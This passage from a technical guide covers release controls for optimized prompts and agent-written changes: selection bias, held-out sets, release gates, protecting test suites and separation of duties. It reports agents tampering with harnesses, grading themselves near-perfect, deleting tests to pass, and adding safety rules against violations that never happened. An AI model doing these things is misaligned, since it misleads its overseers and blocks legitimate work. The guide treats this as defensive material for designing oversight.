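|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 20 | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 22 | 12 | 4 |

Real candidates run on the same cases and share much of their wording, so their errors aren't independent. If every pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At $\rho = 0.75$, the best of 20 prompts on 30 cases would score about 8 points too high, which is still more than the gain in LinkedIn's offline search.

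Giummarra and colleagues estimated how much luck contributed to their own results. To simulate candidates with no real improvement, they took the case-by-case differences between a winning version and the starting one, subtracted the average gain, and flipped the signs at random. They recorded the best of several simulated candidates and repeated the simulation 20,000 times. With SkillOpt's 20 candidates and 50 mathematics problems, the best simulated candidate typically appeared to gain 6.2 points. SkillOpt's actual winner had gained 6.0 points, but it gained only 0.4 on 250 new problems. GEPA's winner had also gained 6.0 points, on a score that includes format and reliability, but it was chosen from three candidates tested on 100 problems. With those numbers, the best simulated candidate typically gained only 1.9 points, and GEPA's winner kept a gain of 4.4 on the new problems. A team can't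 judge such a gain without knowing how many candidates were compared and on how many cases.

A larger test by Lumer and colleagues gave a similar result. The winning prompt in their main experiment gained 0.202 on the 24 tasks used to select it, but only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. Nearly half of the prompt consisted of memorized training questions with their answers. These apparently didn't help, because the prompt gained only 0.090 when it was rerun on the training questions. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap between the 24 tasks and the 500 to the small selection set and a noisy judge.

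The gap is usually smaller than that. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, compared 17 optimized prompts with their starting versions and found an average gain of 7.9 points on the selection cases and 5.2 on new ones. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the selection cases, three did worse than their starting versions on the new cases. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), prompts refined on 150 clinical notes did about equally well on another 150 that the researchers scored only once, at the end.

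### Keeping the held-out set clean

The main remedy is to score the winning prompt on a held-out set. The shop would divide its cases into three groups. The writing model reads the first, the optimizer uses the second to choose among prompts, and the third stays unused until only one candidate remains. Related cases need to stay in the same group. If ten variants of one gift-card refund are spread across all three, the held-out score will partly measure memorization. Lumer and colleagues kept every topic within one group for this reason.

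The held-out set also has to be large enough to show differences between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared two prompts that both got 16 of 24 development cases right. On 120 held-out cases, they differed by more than 8 points.

Trying fewer candidates would also reduce the bias, but it could miss real improvements. In one experiment in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), checking candidates on validation cases helped mainly because the optimizer could try several variants, and checking only one had no clear benefit. It seems better to let the optimizer search widely and to put more effort into the final check.

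A held-out set loses its value with repeated use. Suppose a useless prompt has a 5% chance of passing the final check. If a team tries 20 useless prompts in turn, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, assuming independent results. By then the optimizer and the team have turned the held-out set into another selection set. A team that searches weekly could reach this point within five months.

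The shop can limit this by testing one finalist per search, counting each use, and returning only "pass" or "fail" to the optimizer. Giummarra and colleagues also cite the reusable holdout, a statistical method that permits many queries but adds noise to some of the answers and limits how much they can reveal. For a support team, regularly replacing cases with newly labeled conversations is probably simpler.

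New cases can also reveal failures that a held-out set misses. *TextReg* (2026) warns that an optimized prompt can do well on held-out cases from the same source and still fail on harder or slightly different ones. For example, a held-out set from September won't show how well the refund prompt handles gift returns in January.

The final test should compare the optimized prompt with the deployed prompt rather than with the optimizer's starting point. When Giummarra and colleagues ran SkillOpt with Qwen3.8-27B on document questions, the skill's score rose from 0.620 to 0.776 during the search. But on the final test, the optimized skill scored 0.789, while a plain one-line prompt scored 0.822. The starting skill had probably made the model worse, and the optimizer recovered only part of the loss.

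### Requirements that the metric ignores

An optimizer can also get a higher score by giving up something the metric doesn't measure. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* with GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, which turns written criticism into edits. Their starting prompt for answering questions required citations, short answers, a refusal when the documents didn't contain the answer, and output containing only JSON. The metric checked only whether the answer was right.

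On questions that required several documents, accuracy rose from 19% to between 41% and 54%. But violations of the rules on citations, answer length and refusals also rose, almost all because the new prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON, and the harness cut off every response at 200 tokens. As a result, between 14% and 47% of responses ended before the answer. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, these failures disappeared and accuracy rose further, although many responses still had text before the JSON. A strict parser would have rejected those responses at either limit. A team that uses one should therefore test with that parser and the `max_tokens` value from the release bundle.

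The optimized prompts still contained the instruction to return only JSON. Across the question-answering tasks, they kept the key phrase of each requirement in 61 of 63 cases. This matters for hard constraints like LinkedIn's. A filter can confirm that the refund rule is in the prompt, but the agent may still break it. The shop should therefore run every finalist on the payment cases and check where the refunds went.

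Constraints can also be too strict. Han and Kim tried a gate that rejected any candidate that increased net violations of any requirement. On the same questions, it rejected all 21 optimized candidates, and in three searches it even rejected the unchanged starting prompt when they reran it. For most requirements, a margin like the one in the shop's ordinary gate would work better, with zero tolerance reserved for failures such as forbidden refunds. When Han and Kim instead scored every output that broke a requirement as zero during the search, MIPROv2 never replaced the starting prompt, which broke the format rule in more than 90% of its outputs.

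### What to record in place of a reason

The support manager's commit message for her refund rule was "Let customers choose where refunds go". An optimizer's equivalent would be "scored higher", so the registry needs enough detail for someone to judge that claim later. An entry might look like this:

```yaml
prompt: shop.support.refund_agent
version: 22
parent: 21
target_model: claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929
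optimizer:
  name: GEPA
  commit: 7be04c2
  writing_model: gpt-5.5-2026-04-23
  random_seed: 7
  candidates_scored: 20
  agent_runs: 2400
data:
  feedback: refunds-feedback-v3
  selection: refunds-selection-v3, 100 cases
  held_out: refunds-heldout-2026-10, 777 cases
  earlier_uses_of_held_out: 1
metric: final-order-state-v3
judge: refund-judge-v5
hard_constraints: refund-rules-v5
pass_rate:
  selection: {parent: 0.78, new: 0.87}
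  held_out: {parent: 0.78, new: 0.80}
search_log: refund-search-2026-10-05
reviewer: support manager
```

At the earlier price of $0.61 per conversation, the 2,400 runs would cost about $1,500. A reader can use the number of candidates and the size of the selection set to estimate how much of the nine-point gain was luck. The judge's version matters because a different judge might have ranked another candidate first.

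The parent version shows what the optimizer started from. GEPA stores the ancestry of every candidate, and Lumer and colleagues used it to list which part of the prompt each edit changed, how long the prompt became, and how the score changed. This helps find the edit that introduced a strange sentence. The score changes between parent and child are less informative, because they were all measured on the same 24 tasks.

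The random seed fixes only the optimizer's random choices, such as which cases it samples. A hosted model can still give different answers to the same input, so rerunning the search may produce a different prompt. The shop therefore has to store the winning text and the search log. Giummarra and colleagues keep such a record for each optimized version, with the seed, the budget, the writing model, the validation scores and the course of the search.

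The log should also contain the result of each test case. In one group of tests by Mitra and Mahmud, optimization changed whether 54 of 393 answers were correct, for a net gain of only eight correct answers. Their tool records these changes, the edited sections of the prompt, and the cost of the model calls.

A reflective optimizer can also save the writing model's diagnosis, for example that the agent overlooked gift cards in three conversations. The diagnosis suggests a reason for the change, which may help a reviewer, but it is only a guess from a few cases. The search tests whether the new prompt scores better, not whether the diagnosis was correct.

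### Reviewing the wording

Optimized prompts are ordinary text, so people can read them. Dingler's optimizer accepted an instruction that broke off in the middle of a guideline, which any reader would have noticed. The prompts that Lumer and colleagues examined contained memorized answers, some of them wrong, and a reviewer would have noticed those too. If the refund agent's optimizer learns from real conversations, it could also copy customers' names and orders into the prompt. Reviewers should look for personal data, and a program can search for passages that match the training cases.

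Length makes optimized prompts harder to review. The research agent's two prompts grew from 1,069 words to 3,611, and each request used about 32% more tokens. According to Han and Kim, *PrefPO* (2026) found that optimizers produced prompts up to 14.7 times as long as the originals. *PrefPO* also describes "prompt hacking", in which an optimizer changes numerical limits or restricts vocabulary in ways that satisfy the scorer but needlessly constrain the output. A reviewer who knows how the metric works is more likely to spot this.

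Reviewers can't tell by reading a sensible instruction whether it will help. In the DeepSeek test on document questions, SkillOpt made one edit, an instruction to include attached qualifiers and phrases in answers. Most reviewers would probably have approved it, but it made answers longer, and the score on the final test fell by 6.2 points. GEPA's successful mathematics prompt for the same model included an instruction to give only the final answer, in the notation the grader expected. That was useful for the test, but a similar rule might make a support agent's replies curt.

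Reviewers can check an optimized prompt for private data, memorized cases, unwanted permissions and contradictions with policy by reading it, but they need tests to see how it affects behavior. Experts reviewed the prompts for Ash, the mental-health chatbot, but only an automated check found the sycophantic one.

If nobody can explain a passage, the team can remove it and run the tests again. Each run of 777 cases costs about $470, so testing 40 lines separately would cost about $19,000. Removing whole sections at a time makes more sense. The team can usually delete passages that make no measurable difference, but it should keep rules for rare and serious cases even if the test set never triggers them.

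A person can also rewrite the optimizer's prompt. Lumer and colleagues removed the memorized answers from their winning prompt and kept the rules that a person could have written, such as putting the answer first and giving each claim its own citation. On 100 held-out tasks, this version gained 0.047 over the starting prompt, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt. That was too few tasks to distinguish it reliably from either one. If a larger test confirmed the result, the shop could accept a smaller gain to get a shorter prompt whose rules someone can explain.

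## Release pipelines for changes an agent proposes to itself

Suppose a second agent at the shop reads the refund agent's logs every night. It finds 200 failed order lookups, most of them from customers who typed a "#" before the order number. It edits the lookup tool's wrapper, the code between the model and the tool, so that it strips the "#" from order numbers. This is an agent-authored change, meaning that an agent proposed and wrote it, either for itself or for another agent.

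A prompt optimizer could have added an instruction to leave out the "#", but it would not have changed the wrapper. Prompt optimizers and agents that edit their own systems do overlap, since GEPA also reads records of runs before it rewrites a prompt. But GEPA returns only a prompt, which it picks from many by score. An agent that edits its own system looks for the cause of a failure across many runs, and can then change prompts, skills, tool wrappers or harness code.

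*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as a five-stage loop. The agent collects records of runs, traces failures to a part of the harness, proposes revisions, evaluates them on held-out tasks or replayed runs, and promotes only those that help without breaking cases that used to work. The records have to include details such as tool arguments and error messages, because a log containing only "refund failed" would not have shown the "#".

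Harness code also writes the logs and runs the tools, so an edit to it can change the evidence a release gate relies on.

### AgentDevel, step by step

Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, treats improving an agent as a series of software releases. There is one official version at any time, and each round produces exactly one release candidate. For the refund agent, a round would go like this:

1. **Run.** The current version handles every case in a development set, and the pipeline stores a trace of its actions, tool calls, errors and final output.
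2. **Score.** Ordinary code checks what it can, such as where the refund went.
3. **Criticize.** A language model reads the grading criteria, the trace and the results of the coded checks. It cannot see the agent's prompt, code or tools. It passes or fails the run and labels any failure by its symptom, such as "invalid tool arguments", adding new labels when it needs them. It may not guess at causes or suggest repairs. Its verdict counts only where no coded check exists.
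4. **Diagnose.** A coding agent writes and runs scripts that count the symptoms, look for what tends to precede them, and pick out typical examples. It writes new scripts each round, using the previous ones as a reference.
5. **Write a candidate.** The coding agent combines its edits into one release candidate and states which symptoms it should fix.
6. **Gate.** The candidate runs on the same development set, and the pipeline compares its results with the current version's, case by case.
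7. **Promote or discard.** An accepted candidate becomes the official version. The pipeline throws away a rejected one.

The rounds stop when fixes become rare, regressions keep rising, the gate repeatedly rejects candidates, or clear signs of overfitting appear. The final version then runs once on a test set held out until that point.

The gate uses two flip rates. If $p(x)$ is 1 when the current version passes case $x$ and 0 when it fails, and $p'(x)$ is the same for the candidate, then

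$$\rho_{\text{PF}}=\frac{|\{x:p(x)=1,\ p'(x)=0\}|}{|\{x:p(x)=1\}|+\epsilon},\qquad
\rho_{\text{FP}}=\frac{|\{x:p(x)=0,\ p'(x)=1\}|}{|\{x:p(x)=0\}|+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the shop's earlier comparison on 800 cases, the new prompt broke 40 of the 640 cases the old one had passed and fixed 48 of the 160 the old one had failed. The regression rate is 6.25% and the fix rate is 30%. The fix rate is so much higher only because it is divided by fewer cases, and the net gain was eight cases.

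### Benchmark results

Zhang used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model and Claude Code to diagnose failures and write edits. The last column gives results that other researchers reported under different conditions.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Earlier system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Lite (repairing real software) | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (the same, with expert-checked tasks) | 15.0% | 30.0% | 33.2% |
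| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 17.0% | 35.5% | 36.7% |
| StableToolBench (tool use, scored by win rate) | 54.0% | 73.5% | 70.2% |

These are large gains with an unchanged model, but the starting agents were weak. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, lists several systems that solve over 70% of SWE-bench Verified, though their models and budgets vary. An agent that starts at 15% probably has many faults that are easy to fix, so a mature agent would likely gain less.

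On StableToolBench, the gate accepted eight of eleven candidates, which together fixed 142 cases and broke 25. It rejected the third candidate (42 fixes, 28 regressions), the seventh (9 fixes, 15 regressions) and the eleventh (2 fixes, 3 regressions). A gate based only on the average would also have rejected the seventh and eleventh, because they broke more cases than they fixed. It would have accepted the third, so the agent missed a net gain of 14 cases because the gate also checked flips.

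The accepted candidates broke only two to five cases each, out of roughly 700 that had passed before. If each of those 700 cases had a 1% chance of failing on a rerun, an unchanged agent would appear to break about seven. Either the agent's results on this benchmark were unusually stable or something in the scoring affected them, and Zhang reports no repeated runs that would show which.

Zhang also removed parts of the pipeline one at a time and measured the effect on WebArena:

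| Pipeline | Test score | Development score | Fixes | Regressions | Regression rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 34.2 | 78.5 | 214 | 18 | 3.1% |
| Without the flip gate | 35.0 | 81.0 | 230 | 95 | 14.8% |
| Without diagnostic scripts | 31.8 | 74.0 | 150 | 22 | 3.9% |
| Critic can see the agent's design | 32.5 | 83.5 | 205 | 40 | 6.7% |

When the critic could see the design, the agent scored highest on the development cases but lower than the complete pipeline on the test. This fits Zhang's explanation that such a critic encourages overfitting, although the test difference is only 1.7 points.

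The gate reduced regressions considerably but did not raise the test score. Both results are less informative than they seem, because Zhang counted regressions on the same development cases that the gate uses to reject candidates, and any gate of this kind would lower that count. The number of regressions on new cases would be more useful.

The table's numbers are also inconsistent. Both pipelines started from the same agent, and the complete one gained 196 cases (214 fixes minus 18 regressions) while the one without a gate gained 135, yet the pipeline without a gate has the higher development score. Random variation between reruns might explain part of this. The complete pipeline's test score also differs from the 35.5% in the main results. The direction of the ablation results is plausible, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

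### Weaknesses in the gate

AgentDevel's gate tests each candidate on the same cases used to write it, so a candidate can pass by including a special rule for each failure. The full pipeline's agent passed 78.5% of the WebArena development cases but only 34.2% of the test cases. The test cases may be harder, which we can't check because Zhang doesn't give the starting agent's development score, but a 44-point gap is a strong warning of overfitting. A production agent also has no final version, so saving the held-out set for the end would leave every release without an independent test. The shop should gate each release on cases the proposing agent has never seen.

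The gate has no fixed thresholds either. Zhang gives three principles: treat regressions as the main risk, count fixes as evidence in a candidate's favor, and check that the fixes concern the symptoms it was meant to address. The gate rejected the eleventh candidate, though its regression rate was 0.4%, the same as that of the fourth and sixth, which were accepted. The rejection was reasonable, since the candidate broke more cases than it fixed. But without a limit set in advance, the same principles could justify either decision, and a language model applying them might decide differently each time. Using the conditions of the shop's ordinary gate, such as a margin of three points and no forbidden refunds, would avoid this.

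### Robot skills with deliberate faults

AgentDevel's experiments don't show how often a gate misses a bad candidate, because nobody knew in advance which candidates were bad. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) created bad versions on purpose. Their skills were neural networks that controlled a simulated two-armed robot as it put a peg into a hole. The researchers retrained the networks for 13 rounds in each of four runs. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, they replaced the new version with one damaged by adding random noise, which made twelve damaged versions for each of three release policies.

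| Policy | Rule | Damaged versions caught | Average drop in live performance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No check | Promote every version | None | 14.5% |
| Gate | Test the old and new versions on 30 fresh trials each, and promote the new one if its score is no more than 10% lower | 12 of 12 | None |
| Rollback | Promote every version, and restore the previous one if live performance falls more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds | 9 of 12 | 17.6% |

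Qin and colleagues point out that the gate's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because they chose the amount of noise so that the damage would clearly exceed the gate's 10% limit. The noise lowered scores by 16% to 36%. The gate's rejections of undamaged versions are more informative. It rejected 22.5% of them on average, with 0% in two runs and 40% and 50% in the other two. Some of the rejected versions may have been worse, since ordinary retraining can also do harm.

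The rollback detector missed three drops in performance, all in one run. The drops were 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, less than the 15% that triggered a rollback. When Qin and colleagues later tested milder damage, the detector never reacted to the versions with the least noise. It raised no false alarms either. A team that uses such a detector has to accept performance losses smaller than the detector's threshold.

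Rollback also acts only after a bad version has gone live. Performance recovered in about 0.9 rounds on average both with rollback and without any check, because the next round of retraining usually repaired the damage. A bad rule in the refund agent's prompt, however, stays there until someone removes it.

After a rollback, the robot's networks could still be compared with the best score of a version the system had just withdrawn. Similarly, restoring an agent's old bundle doesn't delete the notes that the bad version saved to memory, so the shop has to restore or remove those notes too.

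The experiment covered one simulated task with four runs. Random noise in a network is also quite different from a plausible but wrong sentence. The results support having both controls, with the gate first, but give little indication of how many bad prompt edits a gate would catch.

### From a proposal to an active change

Zhou and colleagues separate four decisions that products often merge: proposal, validation, authorization and scope.

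The **proposal** stage determines which part of a run becomes a candidate change. At this stage, an agent can diagnose a problem that never occurred. In the *Phantom Guardrails* experiments, cited by Zhou and colleagues, an agent read harmless input that resembled a familiar rule and, in 15 of 60 runs, added a safety rule against a violation that had not happened. Such a rule stays if the system can only add rules, so the pipeline should also let an agent propose deletions. It should also require the agent to point to actual failures.

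**Validation** tests whether the change helps beyond the case that inspired it. Fixing one conversation about a lamp doesn't show that the new rule suits other orders. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing the changed agent with a frozen copy that has the same tools and budget, on later cases that weren't used to write or choose the change. Otherwise, extra attempts or familiarity with the tests could look like improvement.

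**Authorization** determines who may change an agent that others use. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, applies automatically extracted memories and skills only after someone approves them. Claude Code instead saves memories directly, in files that users can inspect and edit.

**Scope** limits where the change applies. The shop might quickly accept a note about one supplier's return address if only conversations about that supplier can load it. A change to the retry rule in the harness affects every conversation, so it needs much broader tests. GitHub Copilot attaches sources to each fact it remembers about a software project and checks the fact against the current branch before using it, because a fact true in one version of the code may be false in another.

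Fu and colleagues propose a "change contract" for every edit to a harness. One for the order-number fix might look like this:

```yaml
change: remove "#" from order numbers
component: order-lookup wrapper
failure: lookup rejects numbers that begin with "#"
evidence: 200 failed lookups in the logs
prediction: failed lookups fall by at least half
must_not_change: [refund destinations, tool permissions]
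disproved_by: no fall in failed lookups on held-out cases
scope: all conversations
rollback_to: refund-agent-43
```

The prediction is the most useful line. If the overall score rises but lookups fail as often as before, the agent's explanation was probably wrong and the gain may be luck. An AgentDevel candidate's stated target serves the same purpose, and the gate logs how well the fixes matched it. That match was 0.41 for the rejected third candidate and at least 0.74 for every accepted one.

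### Keeping the test out of the agent's reach

A test tells a team something only if bad changes are less likely to pass it than good ones. Let $g$ be the share of proposed changes that are good, $a$ the chance that a good change passes, and $b$ the chance that a bad one does. The share of good changes among those that pass is

$$\frac{ga}{ga+(1-g)b}.$$

Suppose 30% of an agent's proposals are good, and the gate passes 80% of good changes and 5% of bad ones. Then 87% of the changes that pass are good. Now suppose the agent can edit the gate's test, and by doing so gets through one in five of the changes that would otherwise fail. The gate then passes 84% of good changes and 24% of bad ones, and only 60% of the accepted changes are good. If the agent can make every change pass, that share falls to 30%, the same as among its proposals.

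If the pipeline rewards passing and relaxing a check is easier than fixing the fault, some candidates will pass because they relaxed the check, even if the agent intends no deception. The pipeline then keeps those candidates and builds on them. Zhou and colleagues describe an audit of real self-improvement runs that found tampering with the harness in several systems, including some edits in the ancestry of the final best-scoring agent.

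They also cite experiments by Guo and colleagues (2026) with agents that verified their own improvements. The agents could keep giving themselves nearly perfect scores while their performance on sealed tasks was low or falling. An external check that accepted or rejected each change improved the results for all six models tested. In EvoMap, a network where agents share tools and skills, over 84% of the approved items had passed the quality checks with tests that checked nothing.

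For the refund agent, five things need protection:

| Item | What the agent could do with write access | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Delete the gift-card refunds that its new version fails | Keep them in a repository the agent can't change, and hide the held-out cases from it |
| Scorers | Count a refund to any card as correct | Pin the version, and read the result from the test database |
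| Thresholds | Raise the allowed drop from three points to ten | Fix them before the agent writes the candidate |
| Deployment rights | Point `production` at its own bundle without a test | Give this right only to the release program's account |
| Rollback mechanism | Switch off a monitor or delete the last good bundle | Run it under a separate account, with old bundles the agent can't alter |

File permissions alone may not stop an agent from influencing its own score. If the scorer gets its refund data from the agent's log, an edit to the wrapper could make the log show a gift card refund when the money went to a credit card. The scorer should therefore read the simulated payment records directly. AgentDevel may have this gap because it lets candidates change code and tool wrappers. If that code also writes the traces, a candidate can influence the critic's input, even though the critic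 has no access to the candidate's design.

When the agent finds a new kind of failure, it can suggest a test case, which a person or process independent of the agent then adds to the suite. A suggested case shouldn't count toward approving the release it came with. Deleting or rewriting a case requires more care, because the edit looks the same whether the test is outdated or just blocks the agent's change.

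An independent test still needs to check that the agent does its job. The robots that Qin and colleagues studied also had a safety layer that blocked dangerous movements. On five of six tasks, it removed 98% to 100% of violations, mostly by canceling the robot's entire action, but the robot completed no tasks. The original test had counted violations but not completed tasks. A refund agent that refused every request would likewise pass a test that only counted payments to forbidden cards. The gate therefore needs cases where the agent should pay a refund as well as cases where it should refuse.

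A proposer and critic that use the same model can also share a blind spot, even if neither can edit the other's work. Zhang used Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout. A critic using a different model might catch more, and a coded check of the payment record doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

### Sixty changes in trial at once

Writing an edit used to take people long enough that release procedures could keep up. An agent can easily write twenty a day. If each must run at limited exposure for a three-day soak period, the number in trial at any time is

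$$20\ \text{per day}\times 3\ \text{days}=60.$$

With the eleven-day plan for payment changes, it would be 220. Zhang and Qin and colleagues both tested one candidate at a time, so their results don't show how well a gate or a rollback works when many changes overlap. The figures below are estimates based on the refund agent's traffic and costs.

Suppose the edits build on one another and the agent starts giving worse answers. Any of the last 60 edits could be responsible, and so could a combination of them, with 1,770 possible pairs alone. If one edit caused the problem, the shop can find it by testing the version in the middle of the sequence, keeping the half that contains the fault, and repeating. Six tests are enough. At 777 cases each, and with stored results for the old version, they would cost about $2,800 in total.

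But each test can be wrong. Suppose the fault costs three points, and three of the six tests involve versions that contain it. With the gate's 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance that all six give the right answer is

$$0.80^3\times0.95^3\approx0.44.$$

The search would therefore identify the wrong edit more than half the time. It works much better for a fault that breaks every gift-card refund than for a slight decline in quality.

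Giving each edit its own canary would make it easier to tell which edit caused a drop, but the shop doesn't have enough traffic. If half of its 14,400 daily conversations go to trials, each of the 60 edits gets 120 a day, or 360 over three days. At best, that is enough to detect a drop of about six points. Detecting a three-point drop takes about 1,600 conversations on the changed version, so the shop could test only four or five edits a day. It would still have to test the edits together afterwards.

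Offline tests have limits too. If an agent proposes twenty edits a day, running 777 cases for each costs about $9,500 daily. The agent would also use a held-out set as many times in one day as a weekly prompt search does in about five months, so useless edits would soon start to pass by luck.

A late rollback is harder as well. If the shop finds on the third day that an edit was bad, up to 60 later edits may depend on it. Restoring the version from before the bad edit also removes all the later ones, while removing only the bad edit creates a combination nobody has tested. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Shang and colleagues (2026) on agents that accumulate skills. In that work, removing the original harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance because later skills had inherited their errors. The registry should therefore record which earlier changes each edit was based on.

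### Batches, queues and limits

**Serial release** puts one edit in trial at a time. When something goes wrong, the cause is usually clear, and rollback removes only that edit. But with a three-day soak, the shop can release only one edit in the time the agent writes 60. It would have to use the offline gate to pick the best of them, and the winner's score would overstate its quality, as it does when an optimizer picks the top scorer.

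**Batching** combines several edits into one release candidate. This keeps a single version line and needs only one canary, but one bad edit spoils the whole batch. If each edit has a chance $q$ of being harmful, a batch of $k$ edits is clean with probability $(1-q)^k$. Assuming that the trial catches every bad batch and the shop discards it, the expected number of edits released per trial is

$$k(1-q)^k,$$

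which is highest when $k$ is close to $1/q$. With $q=5\%$:

| Edits per batch | Chance that the batch is clean | Expected edits released per trial |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 77% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| 20 | 36% | 7.2 |
| 60 | 5% | 2.8 |

On average, a batch of ten releases nearly as many edits as a batch of twenty because it fails much less often, and when it does fail, the harmful edits are easier to find. Batching works only if a gate has already removed most of the harmful edits. The complete AgentDevel pipeline rejected 42% of its candidates on WebArena. If that share of edits were harmful, only about 7% of five-edit batches would be free of harmful edits.

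**A limit on the rate of change** caps how many edits can be in trial at once, and the rest wait in a queue. If the cap is three and each trial lasts three days, the shop releases one edit a day. This is the simplest control, but edits can become outdated in a long queue. An edit written on Monday may no longer suit the version that is live on Friday, so the gate has to test it again on the current version. The agent should also withdraw any edit meant to fix a failure that no longer occurs.

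The shop could combine the three methods. The agent would make edits in a simulator with no speed limit, since a bad edit there wastes only model calls. Each finished edit would go through the offline gate separately, within a daily testing budget. Up to ten small, unrelated edits could then share a canary, while any edit that affects payments, permissions or the harness would get its own.

DeepSeek Harness, a system for building agents from replaceable parts, offers a similar division. Developers or agents can load a temporary component into a running session and save a combination of components for later sessions. Zhou and colleagues suggest using temporary components for fast trials and requiring broader validation for saved combinations. For the refund agent, even the fast trial should use simulated payments, because a change that lasts only one session can still cause a real refund to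 go to the wrong card.

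## Release controls that assume a human author

Suppose the nightly agent's fix for order numbers, which strips the "#" that customers type, has passed the offline gate. The shop wrote its remaining release rules for engineers. A colleague must review the change, someone other than the author must approve it, the commit needs a signature, and its message must give a reason. Software can now satisfy all these rules in a few minutes without anyone reading the change.

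### Peer review

The US standards institute NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and many companies copy. Under CM-3, an organization decides which kinds of change need control, then reviews each proposed change and approves or rejects it with explicit attention to security and privacy. Under CM-4, people with the necessary skills analyze the likely effects beforehand. The SOC 2 criteria, which auditors use to examine service companies, similarly expect a company to authorize, test and approve changes before implementing them, and both sets of rules apply regardless of who wrote the change.

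But a reviewer relies on more than the diff. Suppose the shop once bought a smaller rival whose old order numbers begin with "#". Order #1042 and order 1042 belong to different customers, so the engineer who wrote the lookup tool's wrapper left the "#" in place. She would mention this if a colleague proposed removing it. The nightly agent has only the logs and the code. In its guide to reviewing agents' pull requests, GitHub warns that a coding agent has "zero context about your incident history" and doesn't know about operational limits that nobody recorded in the repository.

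If a reviewer asks the agent why the change is safe, it will answer from the same logs and code, and will probably sound just as confident whether or not the old orders exist. The reviewer has to know or find out for herself whether they do.

@IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese summary of GitHub's guide, lists the guide's warning signs in AI-written code. An agent may get a failing test run to pass by deleting tests or adding a command that makes a failed step count as a success. It may write a helper function that the project already has. The worst errors, such as a missing permission check in a branch that no test reaches, pass every test. GitHub suggests asking the agent for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. If the agent can't write one, it may have misunderstood the fault.

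Reviewers also have limited time. @IT reports that by May 2026, GitHub's automated reviewer had handled more than 60 million reviews, and over a fifth of code reviews on the site involved an agent. In a survey of 200 security and technology leaders, reported in Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026), 40% named the volume of AI-generated code waiting for human review as their biggest software security problem. The survey's sponsor, ArmorCode, is a security company, so it has an interest in that answer. At the shop, twenty edits a day would also burden a reviewer, taking three hours and twenty minutes at ten minutes each.

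GitHub advises running an automated review first, having the author fix what it finds, and saving people's time for judgments that depend on knowledge of the system. It also recommends splitting a pull request if nobody can describe its purpose in one sentence, or if the tests are failing and the diff changes only the tests. The shop could apply both rules before a person opens the diff.

### Separation of duties

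Separation of duties means that no one may approve and deploy their own change alone. NIST's control AC-5 requires an organization to identify which duties to assign to different people and to set access rights to match. It is meant to limit the abuse of legitimate privileges and make it harder for one person to do harm without an accomplice. For selected systems, a stricter control called dual authorization requires two qualified people to approve and implement each change. Both must be able to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organization approved, and both are accountable for it. NIST suggests rotating this duty among people to reduce the risk of collusion.

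When one copy of a model approves a change written by another, the concern is that they will make the same mistakes, not that they will collude. If the model tends to overlook gift cards, both copies can miss them without communicating. Rotating approvals to a third copy wouldn't help. Separate accounts still stop the writing agent from deploying its own work, but they don't provide an independent judgment.

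The highest level of the *Source* track in SLSA, an open standard for protecting software against tampering, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change in a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. Either one uploads the change and the other reviews it, or both review it. Read literally, the rule requires one reviewer for an engineer's edit but two for an agent's. SLSA (2025) calls two-party review controversial and says the project had deferred it for that reason.

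SLSA makes an exception to two-party review for changes merged by a "trusted robot", an automated program that an organization authorizes to act in defined contexts. No one acting alone may be able to influence the robot's identity or code. SLSA's examples include bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, which updates software libraries. The nightly agent fits this definition poorly because a customer can influence its behavior through text in the logs and, if it can edit its own harness, it can also change its own code.

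Two other SLSA requirements are useful for agents. Reviewers have to approve the final revision, so an agent that changes its code in response to a comment needs a new approval. Each approval also covers only one context, so a skill that the shop approved for questions about late parcels would need another review before the refund agent could load it.

GitHub has the most detailed rules for a coding agent in wide use. According to its page on the risks of its Copilot cloud agent, the agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request, so a person has to review and merge its work. If the repository requires approvals, the person who requested the change can't approve it either, according to both that page and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Otherwise an engineer could avoid review by a second person by having the agent write her change and then approving it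 herself.

But GitHub also sells an automated reviewer under the Copilot name. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) began offering full reviews of pull requests written by the cloud agent. A few days later, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) announced that the reviewer's approval can count toward the number a repository requires. This option is off by default, and new commits cancel the approval. The announcement mentions no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote, so a repository that requires one approval might accept it from a Copilot reviewer for work by a Copilot agent. A person would still have to merge the change.

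Administrators can choose which files the reviewer may approve. The shop could let it approve corrections to help pages but not changes to prompts, tool definitions, tests or anything that handles payments.

### Whether a second model is a second party

A second reviewer helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share $m$ of bad changes, and their misses have correlation $\rho$. The share that both miss is

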